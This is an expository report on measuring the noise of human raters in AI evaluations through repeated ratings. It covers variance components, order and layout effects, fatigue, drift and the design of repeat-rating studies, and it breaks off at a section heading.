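# Measuring the noise of human raters in AI evaluations with repeated ratings

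## What a human rating consists of and what can change when it is repeated

Many evaluations of AI systems rely on human raters, who read a system's output and score it, rank it against another answer, or accept or reject it. Developers use raters where no automatic check exists, for instance to judge whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is clear. Each rating is a measurement made by a person, and it may change when the same person repeats it. A rater can give an answer 5 points out of 7 on Monday and give the same answer 4 on Thursday. In a study with repeated ratings, raters judge the same outputs twice, and the researcher calculates how much of the spread in the scores comes from raters' inconsistency with their own earlier ratings.

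### One score, from prompt to ranking

Suppose a company wants to compare two chat assistants on everyday advice. It writes 100 prompts, one of which asks how to keep insulin cool on a camping trip. The first assistant produces an output. Most such systems generate text partly at random, so running the same prompt again may produce a different output, better or worse. A rater gives the output a 5. The same rater might have given it a 4 at the end of a long day or right after three excellent answers, and another rater might be stricter or dislike the bullet points. The company then averages each assistant's ratings over the prompts and ranks the two assistants by those averages. Another 100 prompts would have produced different averages, and if the averages are close, a small change at any earlier step can reverse the ranking.

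Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, opens with a colleague re-running an evaluation of ten models a day later and finding that the top two have swapped places, though the models are the same. The chapter adds prompt format to the list of sources of variation, since reordering the worked examples in a prompt can be enough to change a ranking. It also notes that the right remedy depends on the dominant source, so adding prompts does not help a benchmark when the variation comes from its raters.

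A repeat rating keeps the prompt, the output and the rater the same. It changes only the occasion, which includes the day, the rater's mood and the items rated just before.

### Bias and three kinds of noise

The most widely known account of such variation is *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about judges, doctors, underwriters and other professionals who decide cases. It defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman described bias as the average error and noise as the variability of error. If everyone underestimates how long a kitchen renovation will take, the average shortfall is bias, and the spread of individual shortfalls around that average is noise.

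The two add up in squares:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Researchers can measure the noise in repeated ratings without knowing the correct rating. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, illustrates this with a shooting target seen from behind. The bull's-eye is invisible from there, so nobody can tell whether a tight cluster of holes is on target, but the scatter is as easy to see as from the front. Similarly, raters can judge how good a piece of advice is, but there is no known correct rating to compare theirs with. Repeating the ratings shows how much they vary, but does not reveal or reduce any bias that all the raters share.

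The book divides noise into kinds, which Arnold Kling's review for Econlib illustrates with baseball umpires. Level noise occurs when some umpires call more close pitches strikes than others do. Pattern noise occurs when one umpire is generous with fastballs and strict with curveballs while a colleague does the reverse. Occasion noise occurs when a single umpire calls the same pitch a ball once and a strike another time. In the book's full scheme, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise*, pattern noise is the sum of a stable part, which comes from lasting differences in how judges weigh a case, and occasion noise, which comes from mood, weather and the like.

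In this report, *severity* means level noise, a rater's constant tendency to score higher or lower than other raters. *Stable taste* means stable pattern noise, a rater's lasting liking or dislike of particular outputs beyond that tendency. *Occasion noise* is the part of a rating that changes when the same rater judges the same output again.

Papers on the subject define these terms differently. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses "bias" for everything that stays with a judge, including severity and stable taste, and "noise" only for occasion noise. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) follows the book's usage. It analyzes 239,521 expert ratings of biomedical papers, treating each judge's overall severity as level noise and differences in how judges weight a paper's attributes as pattern noise. Severity accounted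 for 26% of the variance, compared with 18% for the papers themselves. The model has no term for the occasion, so any effect of the judges' moods is included in the unexplained variance.

### Agreement, reliability and being right

*Agreement*, the simplest of the terms for quality, is how well two sets of judgements of the same outputs match. Between-rater agreement compares judgements from different people, and self-agreement compares one person's judgements on two occasions. Papers often call these inter-rater and intra-rater agreement.

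*Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated. It can differ from agreement. Four raters who give every output a 5 agree perfectly, but their scores have no reliability because they do not separate good outputs from bad ones. A rater who always scores two points below a colleague never agrees with that colleague, yet both rank the outputs in the same order. Such a gap can change which system wins if strict raters happen to score most of one system's outputs. But as Arbuzov notes, when the same judges score every model on a leaderboard, a bias that raises all the models' scores equally cannot change the winner.

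*Repeatability* and *reproducibility* come from the physical sciences. The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines repeatability conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, with replicate measurements taken a short time apart. Repeatability is the closeness of results under these conditions, and reproducibility is their closeness when some of the conditions change, such as the operators or the location. In an evaluation, a repeat rating by the same person tests repeatability, and ratings from a new team test reproducibility. The terms fit human raters imperfectly because a rater, unlike a thermometer, can remember the last result. A repeat rating after five minutes meets the repeatability conditions but may only show that the rater remembers the first answer.

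*Validity* is the separate question of whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. A rater might wrongly believe that freezing does insulin no harm, and so give 7 to every answer that says to pack the insulin directly against the ice and 2 to every answer that warns against it. If the rater gives identical ratings two weeks later, self-agreement is perfect and occasion noise is zero, but the scores are wrong both times. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the similar example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If the other raters share the mistaken belief, between-rater agreement will be perfect too, and repeating the ratings with these people will not reveal the error.

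### Disagreement that is not error

Raters often differ without any of them making an error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term *human label variation* for differences between people's labels that are all plausible, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be valid. Careful people will agree on whether an image contains a bird, but they may not agree on whether a comment is toxic. When they don't, majority voting discards one reasonable reading in favour of another.

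The same goes for scores. One rater wants the insulin answer in two sentences, another wants the reasons, and both have followed the instructions. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony stressed that noise means *unwanted* variability, as when two doctors give a patient different diagnoses and at least one must be wrong. Differences in taste are part of what a company needs to measure if it wants to know how its varied customers will receive an assistant. They still make the average score less certain, because an average over four raters depends on which four the company hired, even if none of them made a mistake.

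A single round of ratings cannot distinguish legitimate differences of opinion from carelessness. If one rater gives an output 6 and another gives it 3, they may hold lasting and different views of it, one may be stricter with everything, or one may have been skimming. Their average scores over many outputs will reveal any difference in strictness, but telling the other two explanations apart requires the same people to rate the same outputs again. If such gaps persist across many outputs, the raters hold different views, whereas a shift to scores like 4 and 5 means that much of the apparent disagreement was temporary.

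Few researchers do ask again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on natural language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement. In their own experiment 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 texts in each of four tasks, among them spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, and did so again two weeks later. Pairs of different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time. The same person gave the same label on both occasions only 74.2% of the time. A study with one round would have found that people differ on a third of the labels and could easily have put all of it down to their perspectives, when these people also differed from themselves on a quarter. (The texts were ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary material would probably look better.)

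Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed a grid for reading the two figures together:

| | Low between-rater agreement | High between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Different but stable views | Straightforward item |
| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Rare: shared errors, or values that shifted over time |

It is only a sensible first guess at a diagnosis. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their labels did not correspond to the agreement figures, and on some tasks the experts hardly agreed with each other.

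A second piece of evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and later judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, including their own. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 after removing the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 after checks by their peers. So some of the apparent variation in perspective was error that the annotators themselves would not defend, though a good deal of variation remained. However, reviewing an old label is an easier test than giving a new one blind, because rereading the old explanation can persuade the annotator.

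Raters can disagree with their own earlier labels even when they designed the labelling scheme. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert used their own scheme to label the same three Sumerian myths three times, weeks or months apart. Agreement between the rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29 on a chance-corrected scale like the one above.

### The score model

All of this fits into one line:

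**rating = mean + output quality + severity + stable taste + occasion noise**

With *o* for the output, *r* for the rater and *t* for the occasion, the same line reads

Y(o, r, t) = μ + q(o) + s(r) + p(o, r) + e(o, r, t)

The letters in brackets show what each term depends on. Quality depends only on the output, severity only on the rater, and stable taste on the combination of the two. Only the last term contains *t*, so only it changes in a repeat rating. Every term except the mean averages zero. In this model, the terms are also independent, so their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Each of these variances is called a *variance component*.

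The published model closest to the one above is in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026). It includes a stable tendency for each annotator, a stable interpretation for each pairing of annotator and item, and noise within the person. It differs from the simpler model above in two ways. First, it has a separate term for the difficulty of an item, which can account for an error that all annotators make. The simpler model has no such term, so its "output quality" is the average score that an output would get from a very large pool of similar raters, and the shared false belief about insulin would count as quality. Second, the published model works on a hidden continuous scale and converts the result into categories, whereas the simpler model treats a 1 to 7 score as if it could take any value. That approximation is tolerable in the middle of the scale but poor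 at the ends, where a rater who has already given a 7 cannot go higher.

### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy to check. Two systems, A and B, each produce one output for each of 100 prompts, which makes 200 outputs. Four raters score every output from 1 to 7, and on a second occasion they score all of them again without seeing their first ratings. That gives 800 ratings per occasion and 1,600 in all. The variance components are:

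| Term | Name in *Noise* | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quality | (not noise) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Severity | Level noise | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Stable taste | Stable pattern noise | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Occasion noise | Occasion noise | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Total | | 2.20 | 1.48 |

Suppose the overall mean is 4.0. An output of system A is better than average (+0.9), and the rater is strict (−0.6) but likes this way of answering (+0.5). These add up to 4.8, which stays the same every time this rater rates this output. On the first occasion the rater is in a generous mood (+0.8), arrives at 5.6 and enters a 6. On the second, the rater is in a harsher mood (−0.8), arrives at 4.0 and enters a 4.

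The reliability of a single rating by one randomly drawn rater is 0.80 / 2.20, or about 0.36, so a little over a third of the variance reflects the outputs and the rest depends on who was rating and when. The model also predicts how far apart two ratings of the same output will be. For two different raters, the variance of the difference is 2 × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.70) = 2.80. For one rater on two occasions, it is 2 × 0.70 = 1.40, half the variance for two different raters.

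With only the first occasion's 800 ratings, the company could estimate severity from the raters' averages, but it would know only the combined total of stable taste and occasion noise, 1.00. Four raters with firm, clashing tastes (0.95) and little occasion noise (0.05) would produce the same total. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) could not isolate occasion noise in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* because they collected at most one label per person per prompt. The second occasion lets the company separate stable taste from occasion noise. The 0.80 for output quality still combines the difference between the systems, the difficulty of the prompts and chance variation in the one output each system produced per prompt. Separating out that chance variation requires more outputs to the same prompts.

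## Where the noise of human raters comes from

In the PRISM dataset, people asked chatbots questions and rated the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one participant rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" once at 87 out of 100 and once at 54. That gap is occasion noise, but its cause can't be determined from the two ratings alone. The participant may have read several excellent answers just before giving the 54, grown stricter with practice, or stopped paying attention. Researchers can separate such causes by changing one circumstance at a time. Most experiments that do this used tweets, translations or plain circles, so applying their results to chatbot answers takes some guesswork.

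### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The score model in the previous section assumes that occasion noise averages zero. If it does, collecting more ratings reduces its effect on a system's average. In the invented example, occasion noise has a variance of 0.70 and system A receives 400 ratings on one occasion, so the noise adds a standard error of √(0.70 / 400), or about 0.04 points, to A's average. But a shift that affects every rating of system A stays the same size however many ratings the company collects. A shift shared by both systems doesn't change their ranking, but it still distorts a statement such as "60% of the answers scored 5 or more".

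Most causes of noise can act in either way, depending on how the researcher sets up the task:

| Source | Averages out if | Pushes scores one way if |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sequence | Each rater gets a separate random order | One system's outputs tend to come early or late |
| Preceding item | Each rater gets a separate random order | All raters share one order |
| Order within a pair | The order is random for each rater and pair | One system always comes second |
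| Question order and layout | Rarely, since all raters usually see the same form | The form itself favours some answers |
| Learning and drift | Outputs of all systems are spread evenly over the study | Raters judge the systems in different weeks |
| Fatigue and lapses | The slips are random | Tired raters miss flaws or fall back on one label |
| Vague instructions and coarse scales | Raters settle close calls at random | Raters share a habit for settling them |

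### Position in a sequence

A rater who scores the first output in a batch does not yet know how good the others will be, so it makes sense to avoid extreme scores to leave room on the scale.

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, measured how the order of items affects raters' scores. They showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked where each circle ranked in size among all five, on a scale of ten steps. The workers could not go back, and they earned a bonus for accurate answers. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders. The circles' average scores were closer together when the circles appeared first than when they appeared last. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored somewhat higher.

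The bunching need not be carelessness. Wang and Pananjady model the score as

score = r / (t + 1)

where *t* is the number of items seen so far and *r* is the current item's rank among them, counting from the worst. The first item always gets 1/2, whatever its quality. The second gets 1/3 or 2/3, and the fifth can get anything from 1/6 to 5/6. They prove that this rule minimises the expected squared error for a rater who starts with no idea of the pool and considers all orders equally likely. A perfectly attentive rater would therefore still give the same item different scores at different positions.

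Another of their experiments comes close to a repeat rating. Twenty-five workers saw the five largest of ten circles and then the same five again in a new order. The average score fell from 7.94 to 6.78. A second group of 25 saw the five smallest circles first and gave the five largest an average of 8.99, so the scores depended on which circles the workers had already seen. In a study with repeated ratings, a drop like the first group's would show up as a difference between the averages of the two rounds, which pure occasion noise would not produce.

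The effect can also reverse a comparison. Fifty workers saw the smallest circle first, then the three largest, then the second smallest. Forty of them scored the last circle no higher than the first, although it was larger. Twenty-five workers correctly remembered that the last circle was larger, but 16 of them still gave scores that contradicted that memory.

The effect is probably weaker with AI outputs, though this is an extrapolation. Workers in the circle task were explicitly asked to judge relative standing and set aside prior beliefs, while a 1 to 7 scale with a description for each point gives raters a fixed reference. Wang and Pananjady also exclude full-time essay graders from their model because these graders already know what the pool looks like. The effect would appear as a narrow spread of scores at the start of each rater's session. The average may not change, because good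 outputs are scored too low by about as much as poor ones are scored too high.

### The preceding item

The previous item can push a rater's score up or down. After an excellent answer, an ordinary one may look worse than it is (a contrast effect), or the rater may start from the last score, adjust too little and score it too high (anchoring). In yes/no tasks, raters may also feel that a "yes" is due after several "no" labels (the gambler's fallacy).

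Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for all of these in existing datasets by fitting

current score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × reference score + error

The reference score comes from experts or from the average of many workers. β₁, the effect of a rater's previous label on the next one, is zero if raters judge each item only on its merits. It was negative in two yes/no tasks. Among reasonably accurate workers, a "true" label lowered the odds of another "true" on the next item by about 43% when they judged which of two events happened first, and by about 16% when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. In ratings of news headlines for emotion, the effect disappeared when workers whose scores bore little relation to the experts' were excluded.

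In machine translation, the effect went the other way. At least 15 workers scored each set of 100 translations on a 100-point slider, and a translation that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than one that followed a bad one. In the invented example, one rater's scores for different outputs have a standard deviation of √(0.80 + 0.30 + 0.70), or 1.34, so the same effect would be about a quarter of a point. It would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.70 in occasion variance.

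Order effects matter more when all raters see the items in the same order. All the workers in this dataset saw the translations in the same sequence, and a gap of 0.12 standard deviations remained after averaging the scores of 15 workers. Mathur and colleagues expected little harm to the ranking of the systems, because the systems' translations appeared in random order, but the scores of individual translations stayed biased. Giving each worker a separate random order would turn this bias into noise that averaging can remove. The effect also shrank with practice. Among the better workers, the coefficient β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last.

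These translations came from machine systems, so the effect has been shown for AI outputs, but only for single sentences by systems from 2013. For longer texts, the evidence is one rater's account. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 documents from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator said afterwards that a run of subjective texts might have made them look for signs of objectivity, and so score the next text as more objective than they otherwise would. This would be a contrast effect, the opposite of what the translation scores show. A researcher therefore cannot assume the direction of the effect and has to estimate β₁ from their own data.

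### The order of two responses in a pair

Many evaluations show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. If a rater goes through them one after the other, the second is fresher in memory when the rater chooses.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether presentation order affects ratings of chatbot answers. They drew 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two AI responses, and recruited 106 people. Half read the responses and half heard them in a synthetic voice. Each participant judged 20 pairs, rating both responses on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number. Both groups received the responses one after the other, with the order balanced. Participants rated the second response an estimated 2.6 points higher than the first (p = .012), and the effect did not differ detectably between text and audio.

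A shift of 2.6 points on that slider corresponds to about 0.16 points on a 1 to 7 scale. Randomizing the order cancels the shift. If the company in the invented example always showed system A second, A would gain 0.16 points regardless of sample size, about four times the 0.04 that occasion noise adds to A's average.

Order seems to matter less when people see the responses side by side. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models at once in four panels, with the positions shuffled. Without any position effect, each panel would win 25% of the time. From left to right, the shares were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%, so only the rightmost panel had an advantage. AI simulations of the same participants showed far larger position effects. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second of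 two responses almost exactly half the time. This is weaker evidence, because shuffling the responses while preparing the data would produce an even split even if people had favored one position.

The order of the responses has a modest effect on human raters, which seems to depend on whether they can look back and forth between the responses. When the order is random, the effect appears as a win rate above 50% for one position. If raters judge some pairs twice with the order swapped, those affected pick the same position both times, and therefore a different response.

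### The order and layout of questions

A rating form usually has several questions, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is harmful and how good it is overall. Raters may treat a second question as a follow-up to the first, or tick as few boxes as the form allows.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 annotators to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the form. In each version, three people labelled every tweet.

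| Version of the form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

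The single-screen design produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. In the two versions that split the work into blocks, both labels were rarer in the second block than in the first, which could be due to order or tiredness. In the group's earlier experiment (Beck and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, while the share marked as offensive language changed by less than two percentage points.

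The layout in which raters see AI translations affects how well the raters agree. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compares raters who marked errors in one translation at a time with raters who saw two translations side by side. For the shortest English–German texts, Krippendorff's alpha between raters rose from 0.19 to 0.36 with the side-by-side layout. But for the longest Chinese–English texts, alpha fell from 0.20 to 0.17.

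Raters' scores may also depend on whether they explain themselves before or after scoring. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on consumer reviews in which people who gave a score before writing their review scored good service higher and bad service lower than people who wrote first. The paper attributes the difference to gut feeling, which it says writing tempers. The experiments did not involve AI outputs, but many AI evaluation forms also ask for both a score and a justification.

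Whether raters read or hear the responses can also change which one they prefer. In the text-versus-audio study, readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Some of that mismatch was ordinary noise, since the reliability of a single rater was only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.74 and 0.81. But noise did not explain all of the mismatch, because a statistical model fitted the data clearly better when it let the medium change preferences from prompt to prompt.

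Repeat ratings do not reveal these effects, because every rater sees the same form both times. A researcher can detect them only by comparing two versions of the form.

### Learning and drift

Raters also change as they work. They learn what the categories mean, notice flaws they used to miss, and revise their idea of what deserves a 5.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) measured how annotators' labels changed as they gained experience. Twenty-five annotators, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, labelled AI-written dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Self-agreement between the two rounds was low, with an average alpha of 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for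 non-experts). On average across the techniques, annotators kept 65% of their original labels.

The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but the mix of techniques did. Annotators used the vague category "Liking" 25% less in the second round and the more concrete "Labeling" 46% more, and the most common substitution was replacing "Liking" with "Labeling". Random slips would have gone in both directions about equally often, so at least part of the change was learning.

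There is only thin evidence that the labels got better. Annotators felt more competent, and an AI model given 30 examples from the second round matched the labels of the main set slightly better than with 30 from the first (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap). But the same annotators had labelled the main set after a question-and-answer session that followed the first round, so the later examples may have been closer to the habits they had settled into. Agreement between annotators stayed practically the same, at 0.32 and 0.33.

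Drift can also happen in steps. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label rhetorical phrasing in research papers, with "annoying" among the labels, and label 80 items a second time without being told. They kept 61 and 67 of their labels. One annotator's rate of "annoying" for items from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. On the hidden repeats, this annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. That is consistent with a stricter mood, but two changes are far too few to prove it. The other annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, as one would expect from noise. Because the items came in random order, the jump raised the rate for all groups of papers alike and mostly didn't affect comparisons between them.

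Raters can be inconsistent with themselves when they rescore items after a long gap, even if they have forgotten their first scores. Gailit and colleagues asked two of their annotators to score 250 of the Estonian documents again after four months. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones (0.58 and 0.42), while the two annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68). However, 220 of the 250 documents were chosen because the first scores had differed widely. This selection favours documents that someone had scored unusually the first time, so agreement between the annotators was bound to rise in the second round, even if their understanding of the task had not improved. Each annotator's agreement with their own earlier scores would probably be higher on ordinary documents.

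The annotators in these studies labelled content and did not rate its quality, even in the social-influence study, where the dialogues were AI-written. Learning probably affects quality ratings too, especially when raters gradually discover a system's typical mistakes. It would do the most harm if raters scored one system in the first week and its competitor in the third.

### Fatigue and lapses of attention

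Fatigue may add noise to ratings. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral (with two rarely used further options). They tracked the students over seven batches of 500. Agreement between the students, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average number of identical labels in a row grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end, possibly because the students were paying less attention.

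Agreement was more closely related to how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet than to how fast they worked. It was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The students got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. Abdulmumin and colleagues point to the university calendar as a reason for the later drop in agreement, because the late batches coincided with tests and deadlines and the students spread the work over more and more days.

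It is hard to tell how much of this is due to fatigue. The tweets with short gaps came mostly from early batches, when the students were also fresh and recently trained. The labelling tool hid their answers from one another, but three students working through the same list in the same minute may also have talked, and 0.98 is remarkably high for judgements of sentiment. Without repeat ratings, we cannot tell whether each student became less consistent or stayed consistent but began to judge tweets differently from the others.

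Ratings of AI outputs seem to hold up better in short sessions. In the text-versus-audio study, participants sped up over their 20 pairs, but their average rating did not change. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) also reports that raters of translations get faster as they go. The speedup may simply come from practice. But 20 pairs take well under an hour, and ratings can become more erratic while their average stays the same, so these results offer little reassurance to a company that wants 400 ratings from each person.

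Some raters pay too little attention from the start. Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a pair in which one response was obvious nonsense. Seven of the 53 listeners (13.2%) and five of the 53 readers (9.4%) preferred the nonsense, and the researchers excluded them. Someone who clicks at random would pass this test about half the time, so if the 12 who failed were clicking at random, perhaps another 12 passed by luck.

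Random clicking adds noise and moves the systems' average scores closer together. Skimming tends to raise scores, because raters who skim miss flaws but seldom invent them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares groups of raters who marked errors in AI translations. One group spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. Better-qualified raters following the same protocol spent 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34. A third group, following a more thorough protocol, spent 6.31 minutes and marked 4.66. The groups differed in skill as well as effort, and some of the marked errors may not be real. But a company that relied on the quickest group would conclude that all its systems were nearly flawless, and adding more such raters would increase its confidence without correcting the mistake.

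Tiredness can affect many raters at once, for instance when they all reach the last batch late on a Friday. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing for such shared shifts in data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's preferences. A model trained on shifted data could learn the effects of the raters' state as if they were the raters' opinions.

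### Vague instructions and coarse scales

Even rested, attentive raters have to decide close calls, and vague categories create more of them. In the social-influence study, annotators kept only 41% of their "Liking" labels in the second round, but 75% of their labels for the door-in-the-face technique, which has a recognisable pattern (a large request followed by a smaller one). When labelling the Setswana tweets, pairs of students disagreed 1,448 times over negative versus neutral and 420 times over positive versus neutral, the next most common confusion.

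The invented example shows how a scale with few options turns small shifts in judgement into changed verdicts. Suppose the rater can only accept or reject each answer, and accepts it if it seems worth at least 4.5 points at that moment. Occasion noise has a standard deviation of 0.84 points and is assumed to follow a bell curve. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The *flip rate* is the share of repeated judgements in which the verdict changes.

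| What the rater thinks of the answer on average | Chance of accepting it | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.8 | 64% | 46% |
| 5.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 6.5 | 99% | 2% |

The rater is equally noisy in every row, and only the distance from the cut-off differs. A high flip rate may therefore come from a careless rater or from a batch with many borderline answers. Preferences may also flip often when a rater compares two good systems. If the rater's average opinions of two outputs differ by 0.2 points and the rater scores each one separately, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.70), or 1.18, and the preference will flip 49% of the time.

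Coarse scales add rounding error too. Rounding to steps of width *w* adds a variance of about *w*²/12. In the example, rounding to whole points would add 0.08 to the occasion noise of 0.70, and a scale with only 1, 3, 5 and 7 would add 0.33. A finer scale does not help if raters ignore most of it. On the 0 to 100 scale for the Estonian documents, one of the three annotators scored 391 of the 1,000 texts at exactly 0 and 234 of them at 100.

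The best evidence on close calls between AI outputs comes from Kirk and colleagues, whose participants both rated and ranked four models after each round of conversations. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases, even though the same person gave both answers about the same conversations in the same sitting. Some of the mismatches must be near-ties in which participants favored one model on the slider and another in the ranking.

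When two answers are nearly tied, raters' choices average out over many items as long as they choose at random. If raters shared a rule of thumb, such as preferring the answer that looks more thorough, they would favour one system every time. In the text-versus-audio study, longer responses earned higher ratings, especially from readers rather than listeners, although some of the longer answers may have deserved them.

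## Designing a study in which raters judge the same outputs twice

In the invented example, the raters score all 200 outputs twice, but many studies can repeat the ratings for only some of their outputs. Either way, before rating begins, the researcher has to make sure that only the occasion will differ between the first and second ratings.

### Freezing the outputs and choosing which to repeat

The researcher first stores every output exactly as raters will see it, including headings, bullet points and images. If the researcher ran the prompts again for the second rating, a changed score could come from the rater or the system. The instructions and the rating form also have to stay the same, since Kern and colleagues found that the layout alone can change the labels.

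The safest way to choose which outputs to repeat is to draw a random sample before rating begins. Abercrombie and colleagues instead repeated texts on which raters disagreed, which can seem the most informative, so their self-agreement figure describes hard texts. With the invented example's accept-or-reject cut-off of 4.5 points, repeating a random sample would give a flip rate of about 25%, which describes the whole benchmark. Repeating only borderline answers would give nearly 50%, which is correct for those answers but not for the benchmark as a whole.

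Choosing repeats by their first scores also biases the comparison between first and second ratings. A rater who gave an output a surprisingly high first score was probably in a generous mood, so the second score will tend to be lower even if the rater's standards have not changed.

But a random sample contains few rare verdicts. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of phrasing in research papers, the two annotators labelled about 9% and 7% of the phrases "annoying". A random 80 repeats would include only about seven of these for one annotator and five for the other. A researcher who needs more can repeat a larger share of some kinds of output and correct for this afterwards. For example, suppose an automatic filter flags 20 of the 200 outputs as possibly harmful. The company could repeat all 20 and a random 20 of the other 180. When calculating the overall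 flip rate, it would count each unflagged repeat nine times, because each one stands for nine outputs.

### Hiding the repeats and checking attention

Raters who recognise an output may try to give it the same score as before. To prevent this, the researcher gives each repeat a new identifier and mixes the repeats with outputs the rater has not seen. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people how similar two chatbot answers were. They put at least 12 other items between a pair and its repeat, and began and ended every session with ordinary pairs.

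If the second session contains only old outputs, raters can tell that they are seeing repeats, so it helps to include some new outputs held back from the first session. If the researcher picks these at random, they also help explain any shift in the scores. Suppose raters average 4.0 in the first session. If both the new outputs and the repeats average 3.8 in the second, the raters have become stricter overall. If the new outputs average 4.0 and only the repeats drop to 3.8, the drop is more likely due to raters having seen the repeats before.

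Repeats also add to the raters' workload. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that retesting can increase carelessness, distraction and the tendency to relax standards when tired. Doubling the raters' work may therefore cause some of the inconsistency that the study measures.

A *catch item* has a known right answer and tests whether the rater is paying attention. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were. The researchers rated about 5% of the terms themselves and discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of these right. Using several catch items makes it harder to pass by luck, since a rater who clicks at random will get five two-way choices in a row right only 3% of the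 time.

Researchers can reasonably exclude raters who fail catch items, but they should not exclude raters for rating an output differently the second time, because that would remove the inconsistency the study is meant to measure.

Unusually high consistency can also be a warning sign, since a rater might be pasting the outputs into a chatbot. Shvets compared the expert who labelled Sumerian myths with three families of AI models. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but named the segments differently. Shvets argues that supposedly human labels look like a model's if the segment names are as stable as the boundaries. This evidence comes from one human annotator, so it justifies only a closer look at an unusually consistent rater.

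### Choosing the interval

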